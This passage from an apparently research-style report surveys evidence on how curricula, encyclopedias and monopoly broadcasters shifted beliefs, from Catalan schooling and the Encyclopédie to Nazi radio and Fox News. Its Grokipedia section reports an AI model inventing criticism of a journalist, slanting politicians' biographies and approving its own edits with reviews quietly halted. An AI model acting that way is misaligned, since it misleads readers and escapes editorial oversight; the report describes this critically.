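| Everyone in the sample | 38% | −5 points |
| Native Spanish speakers | 15% | −9 points |
| Native Catalan speakers | Not reported separately | None |

Native Spanish speakers also became less likely to support Catalan independence. So if these estimates are right, the two language groups moved further apart in identity even though their children now attended the same lessons in the same language.

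Caminal and colleagues suggest that this was a backlash by Spanish-speaking families acting to preserve their identity, but they have no direct evidence of what the families did. Support for independence also rose from 15–20 percent in the early 2000s to almost 50 percent in the late 2010s, so answering "only Catalan" may have been more political in their surveys than it was in 2001. Their criticism of the original finding is stronger than their evidence for a backlash.

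In the early 1980s many native Spanish speakers could not speak Catalan, and the school reform improved their command of it. Pupils came to see Catalan as everyone's language, which may have allowed Spanish speakers to learn it while still feeling Spanish. Economists had expected instead that making Catalan easier to learn would encourage people to adopt a Catalan identity.

### Bans that backfired

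The clearest measured backlash occurred in the United States. Before 1917, schools in parts of the Midwest with many German immigrants commonly taught in both German and English. After the First World War, several states banned German from elementary schools to turn immigrants' children into Americans. The Supreme Court overturned such laws in 1923.

In *Backlash*, Vasiliki Fouka (2020) used census and army records to follow the American-born children of German immigrants into adulthood. She mainly compared Ohio and Indiana, which banned German in elementary schools, with neighbouring states that did not. Within each state, she compared children young enough to be affected by a ban with people who had already left elementary school.

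As adults, the affected children were more likely than the others to marry someone of German background, and they gave their children more distinctively German names. They were also less likely to volunteer for the army in the Second World War. The law therefore seems to have strengthened the identity it was meant to weaken. People made these important choices up to two decades later, with no teacher or interviewer to please, so the choices are better evidence of sincere attachment than survey answers would be.

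Caminal and colleagues explain Fouka's result as cultural substitution, which Bisin and Verdier had modelled: parents made up for the loss of German at school by working harder to pass on their identity at home. But Bisin and Verdier's model doesn't predict that parents will more than offset the school's influence. Resentment of the ban itself may have caused the larger effect. Another possible cause is hostility to Germans outside school, which was intense during the war and may have been worse for children in the states that passed these laws. The comparison with older people from the same states only partly accounts for this hostility, because young children may have been more easily affected by it.

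A policy that unites a majority can also alienate a minority. From 1886 to 1911, Prussia increased central spending on schools as part of a campaign to make its population more German. Caminal and colleagues cite a study by Francesco Cinnirella and Ruth Schueler, who found that the extra spending raised the overall vote for nationalist parties but strengthened Polish identity among the Polish minority.

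### Indonesia's rival schools

Religious organizations, like parents, can push back against state schooling. In the mid-1970s Indonesia built about 61,000 state elementary schools, partly to create a shared national identity and limit the influence of religion. Islamic organizations already ran a large school system. *Islam and the State*, by Samuel Bazzi, Masyhur Hilmy and Benjamin Marx (2020), compared districts where the government built many schools with districts where it built few. It also compared children young enough to attend the new schools with those who were too old.

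Children moved from Islamic to state elementary schools. But more children now finished elementary school and wanted to continue, and the government had not built enough secondary schools for them. Islamic secondary schools took many of these pupils, so religious education increased overall. Islamic organizations also opened schools in new areas to compete with the state, and these schools spent more of the timetable on religion than their older ones did.

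Bazzi and colleagues conclude that this response made people more religious and weakened their secular national identity. The programme would have looked successful judging by the number of pupils in state elementary schools, because the competition came mostly at the next stage of education.

### When curricula worked

The cases suggest that a curriculum works better when its content is close to what families already believe. German religious instruction mostly reinforced the faith that pupils' families held, at least in name, whereas the bans on German attacked something that families valued. The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth similarly found that Germans schooled under the Nazis were especially antisemitic decades later if they came from districts where antisemitism had been common before 1914. The Chinese study supports this idea less, because the new books had much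 the same effect on students whether or not their parents belonged to the Party.

Curricula also seem to work better when pupils learn from few other sources. China used one set of politics textbooks in every province except Shanghai, and no rival school system taught a different version, whereas Indonesia's government had to compete with Islamic schools. But Chinese students who followed foreign media did not respond differently to the new textbooks from those who didn't. Perhaps occasional foreign news was too little to offset years of lessons. Students also choose whether to follow foreign media, so this comparison is weak evidence of what would have happened if everyone had done so.

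Rewarding students for the right answer probably helps change their beliefs too. Chinese high school students choose between a science track and a humanities track, and the politics exam counts for much more in humanities. The new books increased trust in officials by 0.45 standard deviations among humanities students and 0.30 among science students. They raised the share with doubts about free markets by 21 percentage points among humanities students and only 4 among science students. The samples are too small to rule out chance as the cause of these gaps, and students who choose humanities may already be more interested in politics. Trust also rose among science students, which suggests that a large reward isn't essential.

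## How did dominant reference works settle what counted as accepted knowledge?

An encyclopedia's editors decide which facts are worth recording and which questions are settled, and readers rarely see them do it. Readers consult the encyclopedia by choice, usually to check a single fact. Nobody tests them on it, and they don't expect it to change their values.

### How an entry carries values without arguing for them

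The most basic decision is whether a subject gets an entry at all. In early 1954 the publisher of the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* sent subscribers replacement pages for volume five. Time reported that the publisher recommended using "scissors or a razor blade" to cut out pages 21 to 24 and a portrait. The old pages contained a biography of Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's chief of secret police. According to Brumberg, who edited an American government journal on communism, it had praised Beria as "the great son of the Georgian people". His rivals had since arrested him and had him shot.

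The length of an entry suggests how important its subject is. iBookBinding's *Soviet Censorship Bookbinding Tutorial* describes how the publisher needed something else beginning with "Ber" to fill Beria's pages, so it made the entry on the Bering Sea about ten times longer and added four photographs. A reader who didn't know about the swap might have concluded that the Bering Sea was very important.

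Cross-references can suggest a comparison without stating it. Denis Diderot, the philosopher who edited the French *Encyclopédie*, explained in his own entry on encyclopedias that cross-references could quietly undermine opinions an editor dared not attack openly. In the best-known example, the *Encyclopédie*'s treatment of cannibalism mentions that pagans accused the early Christians of eating human flesh, then refers readers to "Eucharist", "Communion" and "Altar". A priest wrote it, so he may have meant no insult, but either way there was very little text for a censor to delete.

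Editors also decide which views to attribute to someone and which to state as fact. This choice is especially hard to avoid on a map, because each border has to go somewhere. The news agency JTA reported that in the 1970s the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* drew Israel with the borders the United Nations proposed in 1947, even though the Soviet government recognized the larger borders of early June 1967.

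A few words can have a similar effect. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compare two accounts of how Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed an abortion law in 2019. Wikipedia reports only the signing. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by an AI model, begins its sentence with "A longstanding pro-life advocate", which is accurate but uses the term that opponents of abortion prefer. A program that Koch and Posztos used to judge political writing put the probability that the writer supports conservatives at almost zero for Wikipedia's sentence and almost one for Grokipedia's. Yet even Wikipedia's sentence, which reads as neutral, adopts some of one side's language. Both sentences say that the law applies once doctors detect a "fetal heartbeat", a term that the law's supporters use and that many doctors object to because an embryo has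 no fully formed heart at six weeks.

### The emperor's library

In 1772 the Qianlong emperor of China's Qing dynasty asked officials and private collectors to send in rare books for a new imperial collection, the *Siku Quanshu* (Complete Library of the Four Treasuries). Over the next decade his scholars copied about 3,500 works by hand. They also compiled a catalogue that reviewed each one and included shorter notes on some 6,800 works they had not copied. The catalogue worked more like an encyclopedia than the collection did, because readers could learn from it which books deserved their attention.

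Within two years the court was using the same search to find and destroy books it considered hostile to the Manchus, the dynasty's own people. It destroyed almost 3,000 works. Copyists altered others, including a famous poem attributed to the general Yue Fei, which lost its lines about eating the flesh of northern barbarians. The court also punished people who compiled their own reference works. In 1777 it executed Wang Xihou, whose dictionary had criticized an official one and printed the emperors' personal names in full, which the law forbade. He had apparently listed the names so that readers would know to avoid them.

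The emperor had only partial control over the project. In *The Emperor's Four Treasuries* (1987), the historian R. Kent Guy argues that the emperor had not planned the destruction from the start, and that it grew partly because officials and local scholars used it for their own purposes. The compilers also used the catalogue to promote evidential research and endorsed Yan Ruoqu's proof of the forgery in the *Documents*.

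Only seven manuscript copies of the collection existed, so few people could read it, but the ban affected what everyone else could buy. In *Knowledge Suppression and Resilience under Censorship*, Bai, Jia and Yang (2024) analyzed more than 161,000 books published between the 1660s and the 1940s. They found that publishing on the subjects the court had censored more strictly declined significantly for about seventy years. It revived from the 1840s, when political upheaval weakened the state. Like the figures for the Catholic Index, these measure what people published, not what they privately kept or believed.

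### The *Encyclopédie* and its buyers

Diderot wanted his encyclopedia to change how people thought, and he said so in print. He and his publishers needed the French government's permission, but the king's council suppressed the first two volumes in 1752 and withdrew the work's licence in 1759. However, the official in charge of the book trade sympathized with the project and unofficially let the last ten volumes of text appear in 1765.

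By 1777, under a new king, Louis XVI, the French state was protecting the *Encyclopédie*. The publisher Charles Joseph Panckoucke had bought the rights and won the support of ministers (Darnton, 1973, *The Encyclopedie Wars of Prerevolutionary France*). When a Swiss group smuggled in a smaller, cheaper edition, Panckoucke alerted French officials, who seized some of the crates. The Swiss eventually paid him to let their edition in. The officials now treated the *Encyclopédie* mainly as a commercial matter, which Darnton takes as a sign that Enlightenment ideas had spread within the government itself.

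Each new edition cost less than the one before:

| Edition | Sets printed | Subscription price (livres) | Weeks of a skilled worker's wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, large format | 4,225 | 980 | 65 |
| Geneva reprint, large format | 2,200 | 794 | 53 |
| Quarto, medium format | 8,011 | 384 | 26 |
| Octavo, small format | 6,000 | 231 | 15 |

Darnton estimated that 14,000 to 16,000 sets were in France by 1789, and later lowered that figure. Even 16,000 would be only about one for every 1,750 people. The only surviving list of individual buyers covers the region around Besançon, a town full of courts and soldiers. Of the 137 buyers there, 15 were clergy and 53 belonged to the nobility or the high court. Most of the rest were lawyers, officials, doctors and other professionals. Only 14 were merchants or manufacturers, and no artisan could have afforded a set. Far more people must have read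 the book than owned it, since owners lent their volumes and reading clubs were popular.

Sales of the *Encyclopédie* are better evidence of who wanted it than of how it affected them. Panckoucke reported that some subscribers in Lyons could not read. Darnton acknowledges that many others probably bought it to look things up, but he doubts that most owners failed to finish its introduction, which he calls a manifesto of the Enlightenment. The *Encyclopédie* was also never its readers' single dominant source. The Besançon bookseller who sold it so well also did good business in Bibles and Church history.

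### Party control of the Soviet encyclopedia

The Communist Party controlled both the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* and its competitors, so Soviet readers could not easily check it against an independent encyclopedia. The Los Angeles Times' *When Facts Become Fiction* (1991) reports that party ideologues were still pressing the editors in 1989 to describe Lenin as a "great leader and teacher". By 1991 the editors said they wanted to tell the truth but no longer knew where to find it.

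The encyclopedia became less openly partisan over its three editions. Ribeiro de Matos (2025), in *Encyclopedia Through Its Own Lens*, compares how they treat subjects such as encyclopedias. The first two mix Marxist doctrine with detailed history. The third sounds more neutral but contains less information, so Ribeiro de Matos questions the usual view that it is the better reference work. Readers can discount obvious partisanship more easily than they can make up for missing facts.

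The Beria letter also shows a weakness in controlling print. Once the volumes were in people's homes, the publisher had to ask subscribers to cut out the biography themselves, which told them what the government wanted removed. Nobody knows how many complied, and copies with the original biography survive. Editors of an online encyclopedia can change every reader's copy at once, and readers will notice only if a record of the change exists and someone looks at it.

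### Experiments with Wikipedia

Wikipedia allows a clean test that these older works do not, because anyone can add an article, so a researcher can choose at random which ones to add. With the older works, people chose whether to buy them, and governments did not ban books at random.

For *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (2017), Thompson and Hanley had doctoral students write 43 articles on chemistry topics that Wikipedia didn't yet cover. In January 2015, Thompson and Hanley published a randomly chosen half and withheld the rest. The published articles received an average of 4,400 views a month, according to MIT CSAIL, Thompson's laboratory. The two researchers then compared the wording of later scientific papers with that of both sets of articles.

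In Thompson and Hanley's experiment, scientific papers came to resemble the Wikipedia articles they published more than the ones they withheld. They also studied thousands of existing Wikipedia articles and found that similar wording tended to appear in the scientific literature after an article was created. Part of that link arises because a fashionable topic attracts both Wikipedia editors and scientists. Based on the experiment, they estimate that Wikipedia's influence accounts for about a third of the link.

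A second experiment tested judges, whose job is to decide what counts as authoritative. For *Trial by Internet* (Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues, 2022), law teachers and students in Ireland wrote 154 Wikipedia articles about Irish Supreme Court decisions, and the researchers published a random half. They then compared how often judges cited each group of cases before and after publication. Having an article raised a case's citations by more than 20 percent, and the wording of the judgments also showed traces of the articles.

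MIT News reports that the increase came mostly from the High Court and was largely absent in the appeal courts. Thompson and colleagues suspect that High Court judges and their clerks, who have heavier workloads, were more likely to save time by using Wikipedia. The effect was also concentrated in citations that supported the judge's argument. Many judges may have already decided how to rule and been looking for a precedent to cite, in which case the articles changed the reasons they gave more than the outcome. But those reasons can matter later, because other judges rely on them.

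### Did reference works change values?

The experiments show that a reference work can influence what experts treat as established. But borrowing Wikipedia's wording doesn't change a chemist's values, and citing a different case probably doesn't change a judge's. The evidence that reference works can change what people care about is much weaker and comes mainly from the older works.

In the spring of 1789 Louis XVI invited his subjects to submit lists of grievances. Squicciarini and Voigtländer, in *Knowledge Elites and Modernization*, found that places where more people had subscribed to the *Encyclopédie* in the 1770s were more likely to ask for mass education and democracy in their lists. They interpret subscriptions as a sign of where enlightened elites lived. People who already wanted reform were presumably keener to buy the book, so we can't tell how many subscribers, if any, it converted.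 Their earlier study, *Human Capital and Industrialization* (2015), found that cities with more subscribers also grew faster once France began to industrialize. That finding concerns useful knowledge and has the same ambiguity.

For China, there is some evidence about the effects of persecution, but not about those of the emperor's library itself. Between 1660 and 1788, the Qing punished people suspected of subversive views, often because of something they had written. In *Autocratic Rule and Social Capital*, Xue and Koyama (2016) estimate that these cases reduced the number of charitable organizations by an average of 38 percent in each later decade, perhaps because people became afraid to associate with one another. Xue later found that people in the affected prefectures are more politically apathetic. If the persecutions caused this apathy, they did so through fear, so the finding is little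 evidence of what people would have learned from a catalogue.

### Slant in Wikipedia and *Britannica*

Researchers can also measure which values readers encounter, without asking whether they adopt them. Greenstein and Zhu (2018), in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, compared 3,918 pairs of articles on American politics from Wikipedia, which volunteers write, and *Encyclopædia Britannica*, which relies on experts. They counted phrases that one party's members of Congress use much more often than the other's, such as "death tax" for Republicans and "estate tax" for Democrats.

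Greenstein and Zhu distinguish slant from bias. An article's slant is negative if it leans toward the Democrats and positive if it leans toward the Republicans, while its bias is the size of the slant regardless of direction. An encyclopedia of two articles, one at −2 and the other at +2, has an average slant of zero and an average bias of 2. It looks balanced as a whole, but someone who reads only one article gets a one-sided account.

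Wikipedia was more biased than *Britannica* and more slanted toward the Democrats. About 73 percent of its articles contained at least one partisan phrase, compared with 34 percent of *Britannica*'s. Much of the difference came from Wikipedia's longer articles, which had more room for such phrases. Per word, the two encyclopedias were about equally biased. Wikipedia articles with more revisions were also less biased. Large groups of editors therefore seem able to match experts, at least on subjects that attract many editors.

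### An encyclopedia written by one AI model

In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its language model, Grok. Almost a million people edit Wikipedia each year, whereas Grokipedia's readers can only suggest changes. By early 2026 Grok was making most of the suggestions itself as well as approving them, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026).

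Grokipedia was meant to replace Wikipedia but started out heavily dependent on it. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, found that many of its articles derived from Wikipedia's, though they were longer on average and cited many more sources, good and bad, including conversations with the Grok chatbot. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) finds that the two encyclopedias' articles on politics and conspiracy theories tell largely the same stories about the same people. They differ mostly in tone, with Grokipedia using more language about conflict and morality.

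Some differences are plain errors. The journalist Charlie Savage found his own Grokipedia entry mostly accurate about his life but not about criticism of his work. *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026) reports that the entry described articles that didn't exist and episodes that never happened, apparently in an effort to supply criticism from a conservative point of view. An editor who assumes that every biography needs critics can mislead readers even without a grudge against the subject.

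Koch and Posztos, who examined the DeWine entry, tested whether Grokipedia favours Republicans by comparing its biographies of American politicians with Wikipedia's. They scored each sentence by taking the probability that its writer supports conservatives and subtracting the probability that the writer supports liberals. In February 2026, 89 percent of Republicans' biographies sounded more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. For Democrats the figure was 53 percent, and their average score hardly differed between the two sites.

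A politician's own views explain much of this. Koch and Posztos scored 1,022 politicians from their votes in Congress, on a scale that runs from about −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). By November 2026 the shift from Wikipedia to Grokipedia followed this line:

shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology

A Republican at 0.5 moves 0.18 to the right, and a Democrat at −0.5 moves 0.05 to the left. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum rather than favouring a party, perhaps because the model writes about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. But the stretching is uneven, because the constant of 0.067 also moves a politician in the middle to the right, and only those more liberal than about −0.3 move left.

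They also looked for favouritism toward candidates Musk had supported financially. Republicans in those races shifted by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for Republicans in similar races without his money, a difference small enough to be chance. The comparison included only 58 politicians, so it could have missed a modest amount of favouritism. A bigger uncertainty is that their program can't reliably distinguish an author who shares a politician's views from one who describes them at length.

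Readers have little power to correct any of this. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found no sign that any article had changed between 24 April and early August, while some 13,000 suggestions were pending. The public log had also become unreliable after an apparent mass rewrite in March. It listed many accepted corrections as rejected, including some that were still in the articles.

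### What AI models cite, and who still reads Wikipedia

Grokipedia's own audience is modest for an encyclopedia with six million articles. DiResta and Robertson cite an estimate of 6.7 million visits in June 2026. The site's counter shows 83 million views for its Barack Obama article alone, which is hard to reconcile with that estimate unless many of those views came from automated programs.

Wikipedia and Grokipedia also reach people through AI models that cite them. A count published in March 2026 found roughly 25 million citations of Wikipedia in AI answers, about seventy times as many as the roughly 356,000 for Grokipedia, which was cited most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. AI models also learn from Wikipedia during training. About 3 percent of the text OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020 came from English Wikipedia, though AI companies now publish much less about their training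 data.

Wikipedia may therefore be gaining influence over people who never open it while losing readers. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that human visits over the previous few months were about 8 percent lower than a year earlier. It attributed the decline partly to search engines and AI models that answer questions directly, often from Wikipedia's text, and warned that fewer visitors could mean fewer volunteers. If Greenstein and Zhu are right that repeated revision reduces bias, losing volunteers could make Wikipedia's articles, which AI models draw on, more one-sided.

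## How far did monopoly and dominant broadcasters move beliefs and behaviour?

British radio listeners in the 1920s had less choice than readers of an encyclopedia, because the BBC made all the programmes. John Reith, who ran it from its first weeks until 1938, meant to use that position to improve his listeners. Aspects of History's *Reith of the BBC* quotes him as saying that broadcasters should give the public "what you believe they should like" rather than what it wants. He thought using radio only to entertain would be "a prostitution of its powers". His audience grew quickly. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, Britons owned more than half a million receivers by the end of 1923 and more than a million a year later.

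Reith came to see monopoly as essential to this mission. If a rival station played dance music during a lecture, the listeners who most needed the lecture would switch over. In his memoir *Into the Wind* (1949), he credited part of the BBC's success to "the brute force of monopoly".

But nobody had set up the monopoly for that reason. *British Broadcasting*, by the economist Coase (1950), shows that a government committee on the future of radio did not recommend a monopoly in 1923. The committee rejected state-run stations, partly because it thought a government afraid of controversy would make its service "intolerably dull", and it wanted ministers to stay free to license competitors. Reith sat on the committee, and the objection he attached to its report was about protecting British radio manufacturers from foreign competition, not morals. The BBC's licence guaranteed its monopoly only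 until the end of 1924, but no competitor received a licence afterwards.

Listeners never fully accepted Reith's argument. In early 1951, just after a committee under William Beveridge recommended keeping the monopoly, Time reported a Gallup poll in which 52 percent of Britons thought the monopoly a bad thing and 65 percent thought competition might improve the BBC. The BBC soon covered almost the whole country, so its effect on listeners' other values is hard to establish. Better evidence comes from countries where some places received a broadcaster and others didn't.

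### German radio under two governments

Germany is especially informative because its radio switched from favouring the Weimar government to favouring the Nazis while the transmitters stayed where they were. Between 1926 and 1928 the stations carried almost no politics. In 1929 nationalist parties, including the Nazis, forced a referendum against paying war reparations, and the government responded by broadcasting its own political news and speeches while keeping the Nazis off the air almost completely. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took control of the stations. In the five weeks before the March election, Nazi officials made 28 radio appearances, compared with 4 in the previous ten years.

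Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, calculated radio signal strength in more than 900 districts from the transmitters' position and power and the terrain in between. Much of Germany is flat, so hills alone did not create enough differences in reception, and the researchers also had to rely on distance from the transmitters. That is a weakness, because engineers had put the transmitters near large cities, where people voted differently anyway. To address this, the researchers adjusted for factors including population, distance to the nearest large city, occupations, religion and earlier votes. After these adjustments, the Nazi vote in 1928, when radio was still apolitical, was no higher or lower in districts with good reception.

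By September 1930 the pattern had changed. For each additional percentage point of households predicted from the signal to subscribe to radio, the Nazi vote share rose 0.217 points less. The average district's predicted subscription rate was 18.8 percent, which implies a reduction of about 4.1 points (0.217 × 18.8). Without radio, the Nazis would have won about 22.3 percent of the vote instead of 18.2.

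In March 1933 the effect reversed. Each additional percentage point of expected radio subscriptions now added 0.128 points to the Nazi vote. Expected subscriptions had risen to 22.8 percent, which implies that radio raised the Nazi vote by 2.9 points, from 41.0 to 43.9 percent. The Nazis would still have been the largest party by far without radio, but they and their nationalist partners had a majority of less than two points, which they might not have won without the broadcasts.

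The reversal is the best reason to believe these estimates. If places with good reception had already been less sympathetic to the Nazis, they should have remained so in 1933. Adena and colleagues find the same reversal when they use a single year's signal map for both elections. The size of the effect is less certain, because even the district with the fewest subscriptions had more than 4 per 100 households, so the data include no district without radio. The results for the 1932 presidential election, when only Hitler's opponent had airtime, are mostly in the same direction but too imprecise to rely on.

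The figure for new party members is much larger. Adena and colleagues estimate that radio persuaded 58 percent of those who joined between February and May 1933. Many people joined in those months because the Nazis had won and membership could protect a career, so the broadcasts may have worked partly by showing listeners who was now in charge.

### Were the democrats more persuasive?

Adena and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates of 36.8 percent for the Weimar government's 1930 message against voting for extremists and 9.8 percent for the Nazis' 1933 appeal for votes. Both figures assume that each subscription reached four voters.

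Adena and colleagues offer several reasons for the gap. The Nazis had only five weeks, and they aimed their campaign at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio. Putting people off a party is also easier than winning them over to one, since someone put off can just not vote.

Much of the gap, though, comes from who counts as open to persuasion. In 1930 these were people who would otherwise have voted for an extremist party, a fairly small group. In 1933 they were everyone who would not otherwise have voted Nazi. Judging roughly from vote shares, the 4.1 points that the Nazis lost in 1930 were 18 percent of the 22.3 points they would have had, while the 2.9 points they gained in 1933 were only 5 percent of the 59 points that would have gone to other parties. The 1930 effect was therefore less than one and a half times as large in votes moved, but nearly four times as large as a persuasion rate.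 Rates for messages against a party should not be compared with rates for messages in favour of one without correcting for the size of the group open to persuasion.

### Where Nazi broadcasts backfired

By the late 1930s, elections in Germany no longer measured support for the regime, so Adena and colleagues looked at how people treated their Jewish neighbours. Until 1942, most Gestapo cases against Jews began with a denunciation by a local resident, so the researchers used the number of Jews deported from a city in that period as a sign of local hostility. They also counted antisemitic letters that residents sent to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*.

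A signal one standard deviation stronger was associated with 21 percent more deportations, from an average of about 12 people per city, and 22 percent more letters. Signal strength made no clear difference to attacks on synagogues in November 1938, probably because the party organized those attacks itself and did not depend on volunteers.

These averages combine opposite effects in different places. During the Black Death of 1348 to 1350, people in many German towns blamed Jews for the plague and massacred them. In cities where this had happened, the effect of radio was 2.6 to 3.8 times as large as in the average city. In cities that had a Jewish community during the Black Death but no massacre, a radio signal one standard deviation stronger was associated with 28 percent *fewer* deportations and 45 percent fewer letters.

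Adena and colleagues conclude from the fall in hostility in tolerant cities that the broadcasts changed at least some listeners' minds. If the broadcasts had only shown people who already hated their neighbours that the authorities would not punish them, they would have had little effect in tolerant cities and would not have reduced hostility there. The researchers also conclude that listeners who knew the claims about Jews were false came to distrust the regime that made them.

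Other explanations are possible. Jews in those cities could hear the radio too, and some may have emigrated earlier because of it, leaving fewer people for the Gestapo to deport. Earlier emigration would not explain the fall in letters as easily.

If Adena and colleagues are right, the same broadcasts made Germans more hostile to Jews on average and widened the differences between cities in how hostile they were. A broadcast monopoly therefore does not necessarily make people's views more alike. The averaging model excludes this possibility because it assumes that everyone moves toward the source.

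### How much killing did Rwandan radio cause?

The most disputed estimate of a broadcaster's effect concerns Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a private station close to Hutu extremists in Rwanda. During the 1994 genocide, it urged listeners to kill members of the Tutsi minority. RTLM was popular, but it was not a monopoly, since the state also ran a station.

*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) compares Rwandan villages that could receive the radio station RTLM with similar villages where hills happened to block the signal. It measures participation in the genocide by the number of people whom local courts later prosecuted, and estimates that the broadcasts led about 51,000 people to take part, roughly 10 percent of all participants. The broadcasts also increased militia killings in neighbouring villages, apparently because people who had heard the station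 drew in others. This indirect effect on militia violence was larger than the direct effect on listeners.

The political scientist Scott Straus had already argued in *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007) that writers exaggerated the station's role. Most of the convicted killers he interviewed said that local leaders and neighbours had recruited them face to face. He also pointed out that the times and places of the violence often did not match the broadcasts. These findings conflict with the popular idea that radio caused the genocide, but less with Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate, which attributes 90 percent of participation to other causes. Also, a man recruited by a neighbour would not mention the radio even if the neighbour had been listening.

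In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (2018), Gordon Danning objects to the estimate itself, arguing that signal availability is a poor guide to who listened and that researchers should check it against qualitative evidence about listening. This criticism applies to some degree to every study that relies on signal maps. In Germany, Adena and colleagues could show that stronger signals went with more radio subscriptions, at least until 1933, but Yanagizawa-Drott had no comparable count of RTLM's listeners in each village. The 10 percent figure is therefore best read as evidence that the station contributed to the killing, not as a precise measure of how much.

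### Adding one more channel

In Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, all the main national television networks supported the government's party except NTV, the only national channel independent of the state. About three quarters of the population could receive NTV, and where it could be received depended largely on which transmitters it had happened to acquire.

Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011), in *Media and Political Persuasion*, estimate that NTV cut the vote for the government's party by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote for the main opposition parties by 6.3 points and lowered turnout by 3.8 points. Some viewers therefore seem to have turned against the government without finding anyone else to support.

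This is a large effect, and the circumstances made a large effect more likely. The government's party was only about three months old, so few voters can have had firm opinions of it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow report that the effect was greatest among people who knew little about politics and used few other sources of news. Nobody can measure the state channels' own influence in the same way, since nearly everyone received them. But if one rival channel could take away 8.9 points, much of the government's support must have depended on viewers hearing only its side.

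Fox News entered a much more crowded market. DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect*, compared 9,256 American towns and found that the channel's arrival raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points between 1996 and 2000. Republicans gained a similar amount in Senate races, most of which Fox hardly covered, so the channel seems to have changed viewers' general political outlook as well as their opinion of one candidate.

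The persuasion rate for Fox depends heavily on who counts as a viewer. About 17 percent of Americans recalled watching the channel in the past week. By that definition, Fox persuaded 3 to 8 percent of its viewers who were not already Republicans. Far fewer people recorded watching for a full half hour in week-long diaries. Attributing the same votes to this smaller audience gives a rate of 11 to 28 percent.

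Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, found that nearly 40 percent of the places DellaVigna and Kaplan had counted as lacking Fox in 2000 could receive it. With better data, the same method gives a smaller gain of 0.26 to 0.36 points.

Martin and Yurukoglu used Fox's channel number to estimate its effect on voting. Americans watch a cable channel more if it has a low number, because they reach it sooner when flicking through the channels, and cable companies assigned the numbers fairly haphazardly. Where a lower number led people to watch Fox for an extra 2.5 minutes a week, the Republican vote among those people rose by 0.3 points. Using a model fitted to these data, Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that Fox added 0.46 points to the Republican vote in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008, as it gained viewers and became more conservative. The later figures are less certain, because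 by then almost every cable company carried Fox and the estimates depend more on the model.

### Soap operas and quiz shows

Evidence from Brazil and Italy suggests that entertainment can change what people do without anyone making an argument, although Reith feared that using radio for entertainment would waste its power.

In Brazil one network, Rede Globo, produced most of the evening soap operas (*novelas*) that a large part of the country watched. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) examined 115 of them. Of the leading female characters under fifty, 72 percent had no children and 21 percent had one, at a time when the average Brazilian woman had several. Globo reached different areas in different years between the 1960s and the 1990s, so the economists could compare the change in births after it arrived in an area with births in areas that did not yet have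 it.

Women in areas with Globo were about 5 percent less likely to give birth in a given year, roughly the difference associated with 1.6 more years of schooling. The effect was greatest among poorer women and those in the middle or later childbearing years, who were presumably deciding to stop having children. Brazilian fertility was already falling rapidly, and Globo accounts for only a small part of the decline.

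A rival network that mostly showed imported programmes did not reduce births, so Globo's effect probably didn't come just from giving people something else to do in the evening. Parents in areas with Globo were also much more likely to name their babies after that year's soap opera characters. Viewers seem to have been copying the people on the screen, though smaller families could reflect new information about what was possible as well as a change in what women wanted.

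Italy's case is stranger because the programmes had no visible connection with the voting they seem to have influenced. Silvio Berlusconi built up his commercial television channels in the early 1980s with films, quiz shows and other light entertainment, years before he entered politics. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) compared municipalities that could receive the channels before 1985 with those that got them later. When Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994, his party won about one percentage point more of the vote in the municipalities with early access, and the difference lasted for five elections.

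The effect was concentrated among the heaviest viewers, who were either small children or already old in the early 1980s. Durante and his co-authors found that people who watched as children were less civic-minded as adults and did worse on tests of reading and arithmetic. They conclude that the channels left people more open to populist politicians. Gratitude to Berlusconi is a less likely explanation, because voters in the same places later gave unusually strong support to the Five Star Movement, a populist party that opposed him.

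These programmes probably worked by taking time away from other things rather than by teaching a lesson. Television had a similar side effect when it arrived in the United States in the 1950s. DellaVigna and Gentzkow report Gentzkow's finding that it lowered turnout in congressional elections by 2 percentage points per decade, mainly because people gave up local newspapers and knew less about local politics.

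The studies can't settle whether entertainment moved values more than argument did, because nobody has compared a drama and a political broadcast with the same audience and the same outcome. Globo had years to influence its viewers, whereas the Nazis had five weeks before the 1933 election. Entertainment does reach people who would switch off a speech. In Brazil it also changed how many children women had, which matters far more to most people than a vote, and it did so among women whom a campaign for smaller families might have offended. But the Italian result is not evidence that viewers adopted the values they saw on screen, and Fox's effect on Senate races shows that news can shift a general outlook too.

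### Does a monopoly persuade each listener more?

The table summarises the results. Researchers rarely measured attention share, so where it is unknown, the table lists the main alternatives people had.

| Broadcaster | Reach | Attention share or main alternatives | Outcome | Estimated effect | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German radio, pro-government, 1930 | About 19% of households | Newspapers of all parties | Nazi vote | −4.1 points | 36.8% (against extremists) |
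| German radio, Nazi-run, March 1933 | About a quarter of households | Newspapers, under growing censorship | Nazi vote | +2.9 points | 9.8% |
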